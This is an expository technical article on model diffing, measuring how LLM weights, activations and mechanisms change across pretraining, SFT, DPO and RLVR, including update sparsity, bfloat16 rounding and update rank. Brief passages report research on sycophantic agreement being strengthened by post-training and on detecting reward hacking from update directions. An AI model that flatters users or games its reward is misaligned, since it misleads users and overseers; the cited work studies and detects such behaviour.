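# Measuring how much a neural network's internals change between training stages

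## Training stages and what can be compared between them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Developers train these models in stages, each with its own data and objective, and usually save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at the end of each stage. Researchers compare the internals of two checkpoints to learn how much of the model's mechanisms the training between them kept, altered or replaced. They usually call this model diffing.

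How much a network's internals change between training stages matters to anyone who has studied one checkpoint and has to work with the next. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared models before and after post-training. The internal signal that separates true statements from false ones changed little, so a tool built on it before post-training should keep working afterwards. The signal for refusing harmful requests carried over less well.

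### The stages

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens of web text, code and mathematics, and training adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Many developers then add a shorter round of training on selected data (mid-training) and a round on long documents. The resulting checkpoint is the base model, and any later training is post-training.

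Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers, token by token. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. It learns directly from the pairs, without a separate model to score answers (*DDO-RM*, 2026). The pairs can be easy to make. In *Olmo 3*, a report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) took the preferred answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion.

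In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of the answers that pass. SFT gives the model one fixed demonstration to copy, whereas in RLVR any output that earns the reward is acceptable, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains. For mathematics, the Olmo 3 checker gives 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Olmo 3's RLVR stage also included chat prompts that another language model graded, so the name RLVR fits only part of the stage.

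Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. The student may learn from text the teacher wrote, which is a form of SFT, or it may learn to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent pipeline that includes all of these stages. The learning rate in the table sets the size of each training step.

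| Stage | Data | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.1 trillion tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mid-training and long documents | about 314 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SFT | about 2.9 million examples | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| DPO | 150,000 pairs | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| RLVR | 29,800 prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Distillation | the student's own answers | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The DPO learning rate is 5,000 times smaller than the peak pretraining learning rate, so the stages are likely to change the weights by very different amounts.

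Researchers can only compare training stages if the developers release the right checkpoints. Liu and colleagues published one after each major stage, but a single final checkpoint covers both RLVR and distillation, so researchers can't separate the two using the released weights. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists similar public series of checkpoints for the OLMo 2 models, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and for several other families.

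Researchers also need to check which checkpoint each training stage started from. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which covers 13 checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3 model, reports that SFT for the Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint. Subtracting the base weights from the Instruct SFT weights therefore measures the combined change from two rounds of SFT. Some base models have also already been trained on the kinds of data used in post-training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in mid-training, so some of the changes that appear to come from SFT may have begun earlier.

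### What a checkpoint contains

The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The weight delta is the weights of a later checkpoint minus those of an earlier one. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) calls this a task vector. The relative displacement is the norm of the delta (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by the norm of the earlier weights.

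Activations are the vectors a model computes at each layer for each input token, and they exist only while the model runs. To compare them, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) arranges a layer's activations in a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. The result depends on which inputs are used. Two checkpoints may have similar activations on encyclopedia sentences but different ones on requests for help with a crime.

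Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers pass information along in a running sum, the residual stream. If h is the stream and f the computation of one block, then

hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + fₖ(hₖ₋₁).

Block k takes the sum so far as its input and adds its output to that sum. The blocks alternate between attention and feed-forward networks (MLPs). Attention uses parallel heads to move information from one token position to another, while MLPs transform each position separately.

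A direction is a fixed vector in activation space that represents a property. Du and colleagues computed a truthfulness direction from the difference between the mean activation over true statements and the mean over false ones. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, and a steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to the activations to change the output.

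A feature is a property for which the model has a direction, even if no one has looked for it. To find many features at once, researchers train a feature dictionary, a large set of directions that can be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild each activation. A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a particular task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) adds that the set should be minimal.

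To establish that a component belongs to a circuit, a researcher has to change it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes such changes as interventions on the network's internal variables. The researcher can set a neuron to zero or insert an activation from one run into another, which is called activation patching. The causal effect is the resulting change in the output.

Two checkpoints can differ in their weights, activations, features or causal effects. Comparing weights requires only the two files, while comparing activations also requires a choice of inputs. Comparing features requires both inputs and a dictionary, which introduces its own errors. An apparent difference between two models can arise partly from how the dictionary was trained (see the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). Comparing causal effects requires a task and a great many runs,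 but it most directly addresses how the model works.

### When a mechanism persists

Mechanism persistence means that a later checkpoint still produces a behavior by the same internal computation as an earlier one. To show it, a researcher has to specify the behavior, identify the parts of the earlier checkpoint that produce it, find their counterparts in the later one, and show that interfering with them has the corresponding effect.

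Unchanged behavior is much weaker evidence about a network's internals. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. The researchers generated 100 transformers from each algorithm, and all 600 were right at least 96% of the time. If training turned a sorting model into a counting model, its accuracy might not change.

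A broader test checks which changes to the input leave a model's performance intact. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, call two models mechanistically similar if they tolerate the same changes. By this definition, an image classifier that relies on the background differs from one that relies on the object's shape. The test detects many differences that accuracy alone misses, but it would still have trouble telling sorting from counting, since both methods give the right answer for any list.

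A mechanism can also persist between stages but change in strength. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines why a model gives in to a user's stated opinion, using Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version. The mechanism was already present in the base model, but post-training more than doubled its strength. Among the early attention heads that carry the opinion, the ten strongest in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. Post-training barely changed the retrieval of the correct answer.

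The amount of change can also differ between tasks within the same model. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models converted from writing left to right to filling in masked text. The models kept much of their old circuitry for tasks that suit left-to-right processing, but the circuitry for tasks that need the whole text at once shifted toward earlier layers.

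### A network small enough to check by hand

Similar activations don't prove persistence either, and persistence can hold despite large weight changes. A linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output illustrates both points. It computes y = W₂W₁x, and a positive y means "yes". The first layer W₁ has the rows (10, 5) and (5, 15), and the output weights W₂ are (1, −1.5). Input A = (1, 0) gives the hidden activations (10, 5) and the output 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, which means yes. Input B = (0, 1) gives the hidden activations (5, 15) and the output 5 − 22.5 = −17.5, which means no.

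Suppose we rotate the hidden layer by about 53 degrees, using the matrix Q with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and undo the rotation in the next layer. The new weights are QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹, and their product is W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁, as before. For comparison, suppose we instead change a single output weight in the original network from −1.5 to −2.5.

| Network | First-layer weights | Output weights | Hidden activations for A | Output for A | Output for B | Relative displacement |
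|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (10, 5), (5, 15) | (1, −1.5) | (10, 5) | 2.5 | −17.5 | |
| Rotated | (2, −9), (11, 13) | (1.8, −0.1) | (2, 11) | 2.5 | −17.5 | 89% |
| One weight changed | (10, 5), (5, 15) | (1, −2.5) | (10, 5) | −2.5 | −32.5 | 5% |

The rotation changes all six weights and no output. The single edit moves the weights about a seventeenth as far, leaves every hidden activation exactly where it was, and turns the answer for A from yes to no. (A was a fairly close call, or so small an edit would not have been enough.)

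The rotated network performs the same computation as the original in different coordinates. In the original, a push of one unit along the hidden direction (1, 0) raises the output by 1. The rotation turns that direction into (0.6, 0.8), and a one-unit push along it in the rotated network also raises the output by 1. A push along the old direction (1, 0) would now raise the output by 1.8. A steering vector taken from one network can therefore have the wrong effect on another, even when both perform the same computation.

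This trick works with any invertible Q in a two-layer linear network. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, use this fact and show that the hidden layer has even more freedom. They found weights that still solved the task but whose hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant when plotted. In a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits, they made the activations form two elephants without changing any predicted label on the training set. Nonlinear networks have fewer exact symmetries, however. With the common ReLU activation function, one can reorder the neurons, or scale up a neuron's incoming weights and scale down its outgoing ones to match, but an arbitrary rotation would change the output.

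### Why checkpoints of one model are easier to compare

There is no reason to expect two models that began from different random weights to share coordinates. Son and colleagues compared separately pretrained image models of equal width. The models arranged the inputs in much the same pattern, but their raw activation vectors pointed in nearly unrelated directions until a fitted rotation aligned them. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) finds a faint preference for particular axes in language models. The average alignment score between models was 0.27 in their own axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. Even two models that differed only in random seed scored just 0.30.

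Successive checkpoints of one model are easier to compare, because each stage starts from the previous stage's weights and nothing in the training objective rewards rotating the whole coordinate system. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this on five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models by moving activations from one model into the other. Fitting the best rotation between the two models before moving the activations changed the measured effect only from 1.609 to 1.615. Liu and colleagues provide indirect evidence from averaging the weights of three variants trained from one pretrained checkpoint. The averaged model scored 80.9 on their benchmarks, against 79.7 for the best single variant, whereas averaging would probably have badly damaged performance if the variants had used different coordinates.

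A weight delta, or the angle between a direction in the base model and its counterpart after further training, means more within a lineage than between unrelated models, though there are exceptions. Instella is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to 6 of 64 specialized subnetworks, called experts. When Liu and colleagues ran DPO with the usual mechanisms for spreading tokens evenly over the experts, the top-ranked expert changed for 54% of tokens despite the very small learning rate, compared with 5% when those mechanisms were off.

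### Two demands on a measure

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) borrows two requirements from statistics. A measure should be sensitive, responding to changes that affect how the network functions, and specific, ignoring changes that do not. The paper judges function by behavior, such as accuracy on unfamiliar data. A measure of whether mechanisms persist must instead be judged against the computation itself, so it should detect a switch from sorting to counting even if every answer stays the same. This makes it harder to validate, because researchers know the true computation only in networks they have built for the purpose.

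In the small network, relative displacement is 89% for a change of coordinates and 5% for a reversed answer, so it fails on both specificity and sensitivity. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how alike two models' pairwise similarities between inputs are, ignores rotations and rightly gives the rotated network a perfect score. But at the hidden layer it also gives a perfect score to the network with the changed answer. Klabunde and colleagues state the general rule that a measure cannot distinguish representations that differ only by a transformation it ignores. Ignoring each such transformation makes a measure more specific but may make it less sensitive.

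An intervention works better here because it detects the change. Raising the second hidden unit by 1 lowers the output by 1.5 in the original network and by 2.5 in the edited one. In the rotated network, the same test works only if the researcher first finds the rotated direction and intervenes along it. For any of these measures, a value is evidence of a large change only when compared with a null baseline, which is the value the measure takes when nothing of interest has happened.

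## Counting how many weights changed

The simplest measures of change compare the weights directly. One is the relative displacement, ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖ / ‖θ⁰‖, where θ⁰ stands for the earlier weights and θ¹ for the later ones. The other is update sparsity, the fraction of the weights that did not change at all. If k of the n weights differ between the two checkpoints, then

update sparsity = 1 − k / n.

A sparse update does not make the model itself sparse, since the weights that stay put keep their old values.

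In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) computed both numbers for the released Olmo 3 checkpoints. Two long stretches of pretraining moved the weights by 37% and 38% of their norm, and SFT moved them by 15% to 16%. Each of these left at most 1% of the weights unchanged. The later DPO and RLVR stages moved the weights by only 0.04% to 0.11% and left 61% to 79% unchanged.

### Sparse updates after reinforcement learning

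*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten publicly released models, covering seven training algorithms, with the checkpoints they started from. Reinforcement learning or preference training had left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning run directly on the base model. The changes were spread about evenly across layers and weight matrices.

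The researchers then tested whether training only the changed weights was enough to match full training. They marked every weight that differed at the end of a full training run, went back to the starting checkpoint, and trained again on the same data with the same settings, updating only the marked weights. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps. The retrained models did slightly better than the fully trained ones. The DPO model averaged 41.9 over five tests, compared with 40.3 for full training, and the PRIME model scored 72.2 on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8.

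The retrained models also ended up with weights similar to those of the fully trained models. If two weights count as equal when they differ by at most 10⁻⁵, the models agreed on 94.0% of their weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, they agreed on all of them.

These agreement figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the frozen weights match automatically. With PRIME, about 80% of the weights lay outside the marked set, so 90.5% overall means that only about half of the retrained weights matched. Agreement at the looser tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is very weak evidence, because the starting checkpoint, before any DPO, would probably match the finished model on nearly every weight. Shiromani measured a relative displacement of 0.084% for the DPO stage of Tülu 3, the 8-billion-parameter model on which the DPO experiment was based. A weight of 0.02 that changed by that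 proportion would move by only about 0.000017.

The accuracy result is better supported, but it doesn't show that the marked weights are special. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) picked 1% of the weights in small Qwen2.5 models at random, froze the rest and ran RLVR. Nearly all of the 20 random subsets matched or beat full training, although any two subsets overlapped by only about 0.5%. Performance fell sharply when they trained fewer than about 0.01% of the weights.

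The choice of weights may matter more when the subset is very small. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) trained only the 0.1% of weights to which a model's output probabilities were most sensitive. This recovered 85% of the gain from full training, and random subsets of the same size did much worse. Learning rates may explain part of the difference between this result and that of Adewuyi and colleagues, who searched for the best rate at each subset size and found that at 1% it was a hundred times the usual rate.

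### How rounding hides small updates

A weight can look unchanged even though training kept computing updates for it. Most developers release their models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Seven fraction bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gap between neighboring values grows with the size of the number and is always between 0.39% and 0.78% of it. Computers round each result to the nearest available value, so a change smaller than half the gap disappears.

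A weight of 0.02 is stored in bfloat16 as 0.020020, the closest available value. Its neighbors are 0.019897 and 0.020142, so the gap is 0.000122 and half the gap is 0.000061. Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient (the signal for which way and how strongly to change it) so that a typical step is about as large as the learning rate. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) uses a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for RLVR. One such step takes the weight to 0.020023, which rounds back to 0.020020 because the step is about 20 times smaller than half the gap.

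The small steps add up only if the training software keeps a master copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format whose gaps are 65,536 times smaller than bfloat16's. After 21 steps in the same direction, the total exceeds half the bfloat16 gap, and the bfloat16 value changes from 0.020020 to 0.020142. Without a master copy, every step starts again from 0.020020, so the weight never changes.

Smaller weights have smaller gaps, so at the same learning rate a weight of 0.0005 would change on the first step. The learning rate matters just as much. In the Instella pipeline, SFT used a peak rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, enough to change the weight of 0.02 in one step. At the DPO rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, the same change would take 763 steps in the same direction.

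Miahi and Belilovsky observed this at full scale, in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. A weight can therefore have a nonzero gradient at every step and still show no change in bfloat16. Mukherjee and colleagues described about 70% of the weights in a PRIME run as untouched throughout training, but this doesn't mean that those weights had no gradient.

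### Which weights count as unchanged

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, object that a fixed tolerance ignores the size of the weight. A weight that doubles from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ counts as unchanged, although bfloat16 can represent more than a hundred values between the two.

The fixed tolerance can also make the opposite error and report a difference between two numbers that round to the same bfloat16 value. This can't happen when both files are already in bfloat16, so for such released checkpoints the fixed tolerance can only overstate sparsity. It does so only among weights smaller than about 0.002, because adjacent bfloat16 values above that size are more than 10⁻⁵ apart. Those small weights are also the ones that small updates can change most easily.

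Zhu and colleagues instead call a weight unchanged if its values before and after training differ by at most 0.1% of the larger one. Two distinct bfloat16 numbers always differ by more than that, so the test amounts to checking for exact equality. By this test, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged after RLVR, and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT.

The choice of test can greatly change the count for a single model. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the fixed tolerance to DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, two models that Zhu and colleagues had tested for exact equality. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated their count with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, which is close to an exact test.

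| Model | Training | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, exact or nearly exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | RLVR | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder 1.5B | RLVR | 70.3% | 45.5% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | Reinforcement learning | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus 7B KTO | Preference training | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | Reinforcement learning | 68.5% | 68.1% |

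The drop is more than 20 percentage points for some models and almost zero for others, so no single correction would fix the older figures. Shiromani independently found that 76% of Tülu 3's weights were bit-for-bit identical.

Even under a stricter test, results for the two kinds of training overlap somewhat. At the fixed tolerance, one SFT model that Wu and colleagues examined had 60.4% of its weights unchanged, while one reinforcement learning model had only 46.5%.

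### How much of the sparsity comes from number formats

The second objection is that rounding may cause the apparent sparsity by hiding small updates. If so, making the updates larger should reduce the sparsity. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of it disappeared. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, Shenfeld and colleagues eliminated it by training entirely in float32.

Shiromani separated the effects of precision and training method by running SFT and DPO on the same small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with the same data and learning rates. Each run lasted 600 steps and used either a float32 master copy of the weights or bfloat16 weights alone.

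| Learning rate | Unchanged without master copy (SFT / DPO) | Unchanged with master copy (both) | Relative displacement with master copy (SFT / DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 99% / 99% | 0% | 0.13% / 0.03% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 90% / 91% | 0% | 0.60% / 0.29% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 36% / 37% | 0% | 3.7% / 3.0% |

At the highest rate, other random seeds left up to 46% unchanged. Without a master copy, how many weights freeze depends almost entirely on the learning rate and hardly at all on whether the method is SFT or DPO. With a master copy, both methods change essentially every weight when the comparison uses float32. A short run of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems gave the same result.

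Sparsity can also appear after training, when the weights are rounded for storage. Shiromani repeated the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B twice from its published recipe, keeping a float32 master copy of the weights. Rounding the finished weights to bfloat16 left 47.8% of them identical to the starting checkpoint in one run and 47.9% in the other. The released model also has 47.9% of its weights unchanged, so storage rounding can account for all of its sparsity.

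The optimizer also affects the count. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that RLVR with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changed only 0.02% to 0.46% of the weights, sometimes nearly 500 times fewer than with Adam, and reported equal or better performance.

Unlike Adam, SGD does not rescale gradients, so a weight with a small gradient gets a small update, which is more likely to be lost to rounding.

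Rounding doesn't explain everything, however. Zhu and colleagues point out that their training software kept its optimizer state in float32. They also note that separate runs from one base model tended to change the same weights, so some property of the base model must influence which weights visibly change.

### Near-policy data

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to near-policy data, meaning text that the model is likely to write itself. In most reinforcement learning, a model learns from answers it has just produced. It already gives those answers a high probability, so its weights should need little adjustment.

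To separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm, Mukherjee and colleagues looked at cases that break the usual pairing of the two. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in one run and 69.4% in another. DPO on unfamiliar data left 6.8% unchanged in one model and 7.7% in another. A penalty for drifting from the starting model made almost no difference, with 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

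The DPO figure of 7.7% for Zephyr is doubtful. Shiromani compared Zephyr with the SFT checkpoint from which its DPO stage started and found that 26% of the weights were identical. A fixed tolerance cannot give a lower figure than an exact test on the same two bfloat16 files, so Mukherjee and colleagues probably used a different starting checkpoint. If it was the base model, their figure covers SFT as well as DPO.

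Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why near-policy data might matter. They prove that the expected gradient gᵢ of weight i satisfies

|gᵢ| ≤ s √Fᵢ,

where Fᵢ measures how sensitive the model's probabilities for its own answers are to that weight. In SFT, the factor s grows with the mismatch between the training answers and the answers the model would give, so near-policy data lowers the limit on every gradient. In RLVR, s depends on how much the rewards vary between answers to the same prompt.

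Small gradients don't guarantee small weight changes, though. Adam rescales gradients, and a weak but steady gradient can move a weight far over many steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their bound covers the gradient at one moment, not the accumulated change.

Despite the criticism, exact tests still find far more unchanged weights after RLVR than after SFT in most released models. Small learning rates and 16-bit storage must be part of the explanation, and in practice they are hard to separate from the training method. Miahi and Belilovsky found that RLVR became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so developers can't simply run it at typical SFT rates.

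The training method can still affect how far the weights move. In Shiromani's runs with a master copy, SFT moved the weights about four times as far as DPO at the lowest learning rate and 1.2 times as far at the highest. Near-policy data may also shorten the distance, and a shorter distance leaves more weights unchanged after rounding. Testing this properly would require runs that differ only in their data, with the same learning rate, optimizer and number format.

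### What the count shows about mechanisms

A model running in bfloat16 computes with the rounded weights, so a training update that doesn't change a weight's stored value has no effect on what the model computes. If none of the stored weights in a component change, the component computes the same function of its inputs, but those inputs may have changed because they depend on earlier layers.

Even when most weights are unchanged, nearly all components probably contain some that changed. If 80% of a model's weights are unchanged and the changes are spread evenly, each neuron with 4,096 incoming weights has about 800 that changed.

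The count can't replace a test of the mechanism. In the small network from the previous section, the single edit that reversed an answer gives an update sparsity of 83%, while the rotation that changed no answer gives 0%. Tiny and large changes also count the same, and the count doesn't measure how strongly the output depends on the changed weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the weights of layer normalization, which rescales activations between blocks, almost never changed. These weights usually start pretraining at 1. Just above 1, a change must reach about 0.0039, half the gap between neighboring bfloat16 values, to alter the stored value. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, that would take about 1,300 steps in the same direction. The weights could therefore have stayed the same because of the number format rather than because reinforcement learning tends to preserve that part of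 the model.

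## The rank, spectrum and location of weight updates

Two training stages can change the same number of weights and still alter a weight matrix in very different ways. Researchers therefore also take the weight delta of a single matrix, ΔW, and ask how many independent directions it contains, how it affects the structure of the original matrix, and which entries it changes.

### Two meanings of rank

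The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors vᵢ are perpendicular directions in the input space, the uᵢ are perpendicular directions in the output space, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … set the strength of each term. For an input activation h, term i adds uᵢ to the output, scaled by σᵢ and by the component of h along vᵢ. An update with only one term has rank one and can only add multiples of a single output vector, whatever the input.

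The numerical rank is the number of singular values above a tiny threshold. The stable rank takes their sizes into account:

stable rank = ‖ΔW‖² / σ₁² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²,

where ‖ΔW‖ is the same norm as in the relative displacement (the Frobenius norm). Suppose an update has one singular value of 1 and 999 of 0.001. Its numerical rank is 1,000, but its stable rank is 1 + 999 × 0.000001, or about 1.001.

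The rank and sparsity of a weight update are independent. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry changes only 0.1% of the entries, but the update has a numerical and stable rank of 1,000. Adding 0.01 to every entry produces an update of rank one.

### Why sparse updates have nearly full rank

Mukherjee and colleagues measured the numerical rank of the updates in four models after reinforcement learning or preference training. The average rank was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. They concluded that training changes few weights but that those weights span almost the whole space of possible updates.

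Nearly any scattered pattern of changes would give the same result. Suppose a rank-one update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has all its entries equal, and rounding to bfloat16 erases a random 80% of them. The remaining rows are almost certainly linearly independent, so the numerical rank jumps from 1 to 4,096. The stable rank rises only to about 5, because the squared norm falls to 20% of its old value and σ₁² falls to 4%. A numerical rank at 99% of the maximum is therefore compatible with an update to each matrix that was essentially rank-one before rounding.

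### How much rank reinforcement learning needs

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the rank of the update before training starts. It freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows. The update is their product BA, so its rank can't exceed r. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-one adapter has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. According to Zhu and colleagues, Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab found that even rank-one adapters can match full training in reinforcement learning.

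Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, obtained a similar result with RLVR on hard mathematics problems, starting from Qwen3 8B. A rank-one adapter reached 79.3% accuracy and full training reached 77.3%. Full training varied by several points between random seeds, so the two-point difference is best treated as a tie.

These results show that a low-rank update is sufficient, but full training might still find a different kind of solution. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, examined this by decomposing the updates of fully trained models. They kept only the largest singular component of each matrix's update, scaled it up to the norm of the whole update and added it to the base model. The resulting models had, on average, 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. SFT and distillation updates,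 which were 10 to 100 times larger, needed many more components.

The 99% figure is a ratio of accuracies, so it includes what the base model could already do. If training had raised accuracy from 50% to 80%, the rank-one version would score 79.3%, which is 98% of the gain. That is still a surprisingly large share for an update that Mukherjee and colleagues would count as full-rank. Several of the next largest components, each added alone, also improved reasoning substantially.

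The leading component may also help detect when a model is learning to exploit flaws in its reward. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compared the leading output direction of the update at training steps 20 and 80. The two directions were less alike when this happened than when the model trained normally.

A higher rank limit doesn't guarantee an update with a higher effective rank. Kazakov and Javat measured an effective rank based on entropy, which equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero.

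| Maximum rank of adapter | Effective rank of update | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.7 | 78.1% |
| 64 | 13.8 | 73.1% |
| 256 | 18.0 | 2.3% |

Raising the limit 32-fold raised the effective rank less than fourfold. The adapter that failed had the highest effective rank of the three, so low effective rank can't explain the failure. Full training produced a lower effective rank than two other kinds of adapter, DoRA and QuanTA, which trained less than 0.6% as many weights and performed about as well. The collapse at high rank also depends on the training recipe. Kazakov and Javat held the learning rate and other settings fixed across ranks, and they note that Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model.

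### Changes to the spectrum

The weights of a model have singular values too, and the list of them is the spectrum of the matrix. The leading singular directions are those with the largest values, along which the matrix amplifies its input most. Zhu and colleagues measured how much training changes the spectrum as

spectral drift = ‖σ(W¹) − σ(W⁰)‖ / ‖σ(W⁰)‖,

where σ(W⁰) and σ(W¹) list the singular values before and after.

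They also measured how far the leading directions turned. If the columns of U⁰ and U¹ are the k leading output directions before and after training, the singular values of (U⁰)ᵀU¹ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. If every angle is zero, the subspaces are identical. An angle of 90 degrees means one subspace contains a direction perpendicular to every direction in the other.

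RLVR hardly changed the spectrum or rotated the leading subspaces, while SFT did both much more. The contrast also held between SFT and reinforcement learning models that were trained separately from Qwen3-14B-Base and had similar mathematics scores. Zhu and colleagues concluded that RLVR preserves the geometry of the pretrained model.

However, a small update can't change the spectrum much, whatever its direction, because the spectral drift of a matrix never exceeds its relative displacement. SFT moved Olmo 3's weights more than a hundred times as far as DPO or RLVR did, so a large difference in drift between such stages is unsurprising.

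A similar limit applies to the angles. The sine of the largest principal angle is at most the largest singular value of ΔW divided by the gap between σₖ and σₖ₊₁ in the original weights. This limit is useful only when the gap is large. In a 2 by 2 matrix with 5 and 4.99 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, replacing the zeros with 0.005 is a relative displacement of only 0.1%, but it turns the leading direction by 22.5 degrees. With 5 and 1 on the diagonal, the same edit turns it by 0.07 degrees. A small update can therefore produce a large angle when two of the original singular values are nearly equal.

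A fairer test compares the spectral change with that of a random update of the same size. To a first approximation, ΔW changes singular value i by uᵢᵀΔWvᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are now the singular vectors of the original weights. An n by n matrix can change in n² independent directions, and only n of them alter its singular values. A random update therefore has about 1/n of its squared norm in those n directions, or 1/√n of its norm, which is 2.6% for a matrix 1,536 wide.

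*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, made this comparison on a 1.5-billion-parameter model after more than 3,000 RLVR updates. The change in singular values was 3% of the size of the whole update, close to what a random update of the same size would produce. On a scale where a random update scores 1, the averages for different types of matrix ranged from 1.02 to 1.35 for RLVR and from 89 to 1,364 for the SFT stage before it. SFT is the unusual case because it changed the singular values far more than the size of its update would predict, mainly by shrinking them.

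The same paper tested whether the small spectral changes matter. Restoring the original singular values after RLVR, while keeping the new singular vectors, preserved most of the reasoning gain. Putting the new singular values into the original model did not produce a comparable gain. In a training run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, allowing the singular values to change raised accuracy only from 29.4% to 29.6%. Most of what RLVR teaches a model must therefore lie in how the singular vectors rotate, and these rotations can be small.

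### Where the changes land

To compare the locations of two updates, researchers mark each entry of a matrix as changed or unchanged. The Jaccard overlap of two such masks is the number of positions that changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one. If the runs change fractions p and q of the weights independently, the expected overlap is

pq / (p + q − pq).

Two runs that each change 60% of the weights would therefore overlap by 0.36 / 0.84 = 0.43 by chance.

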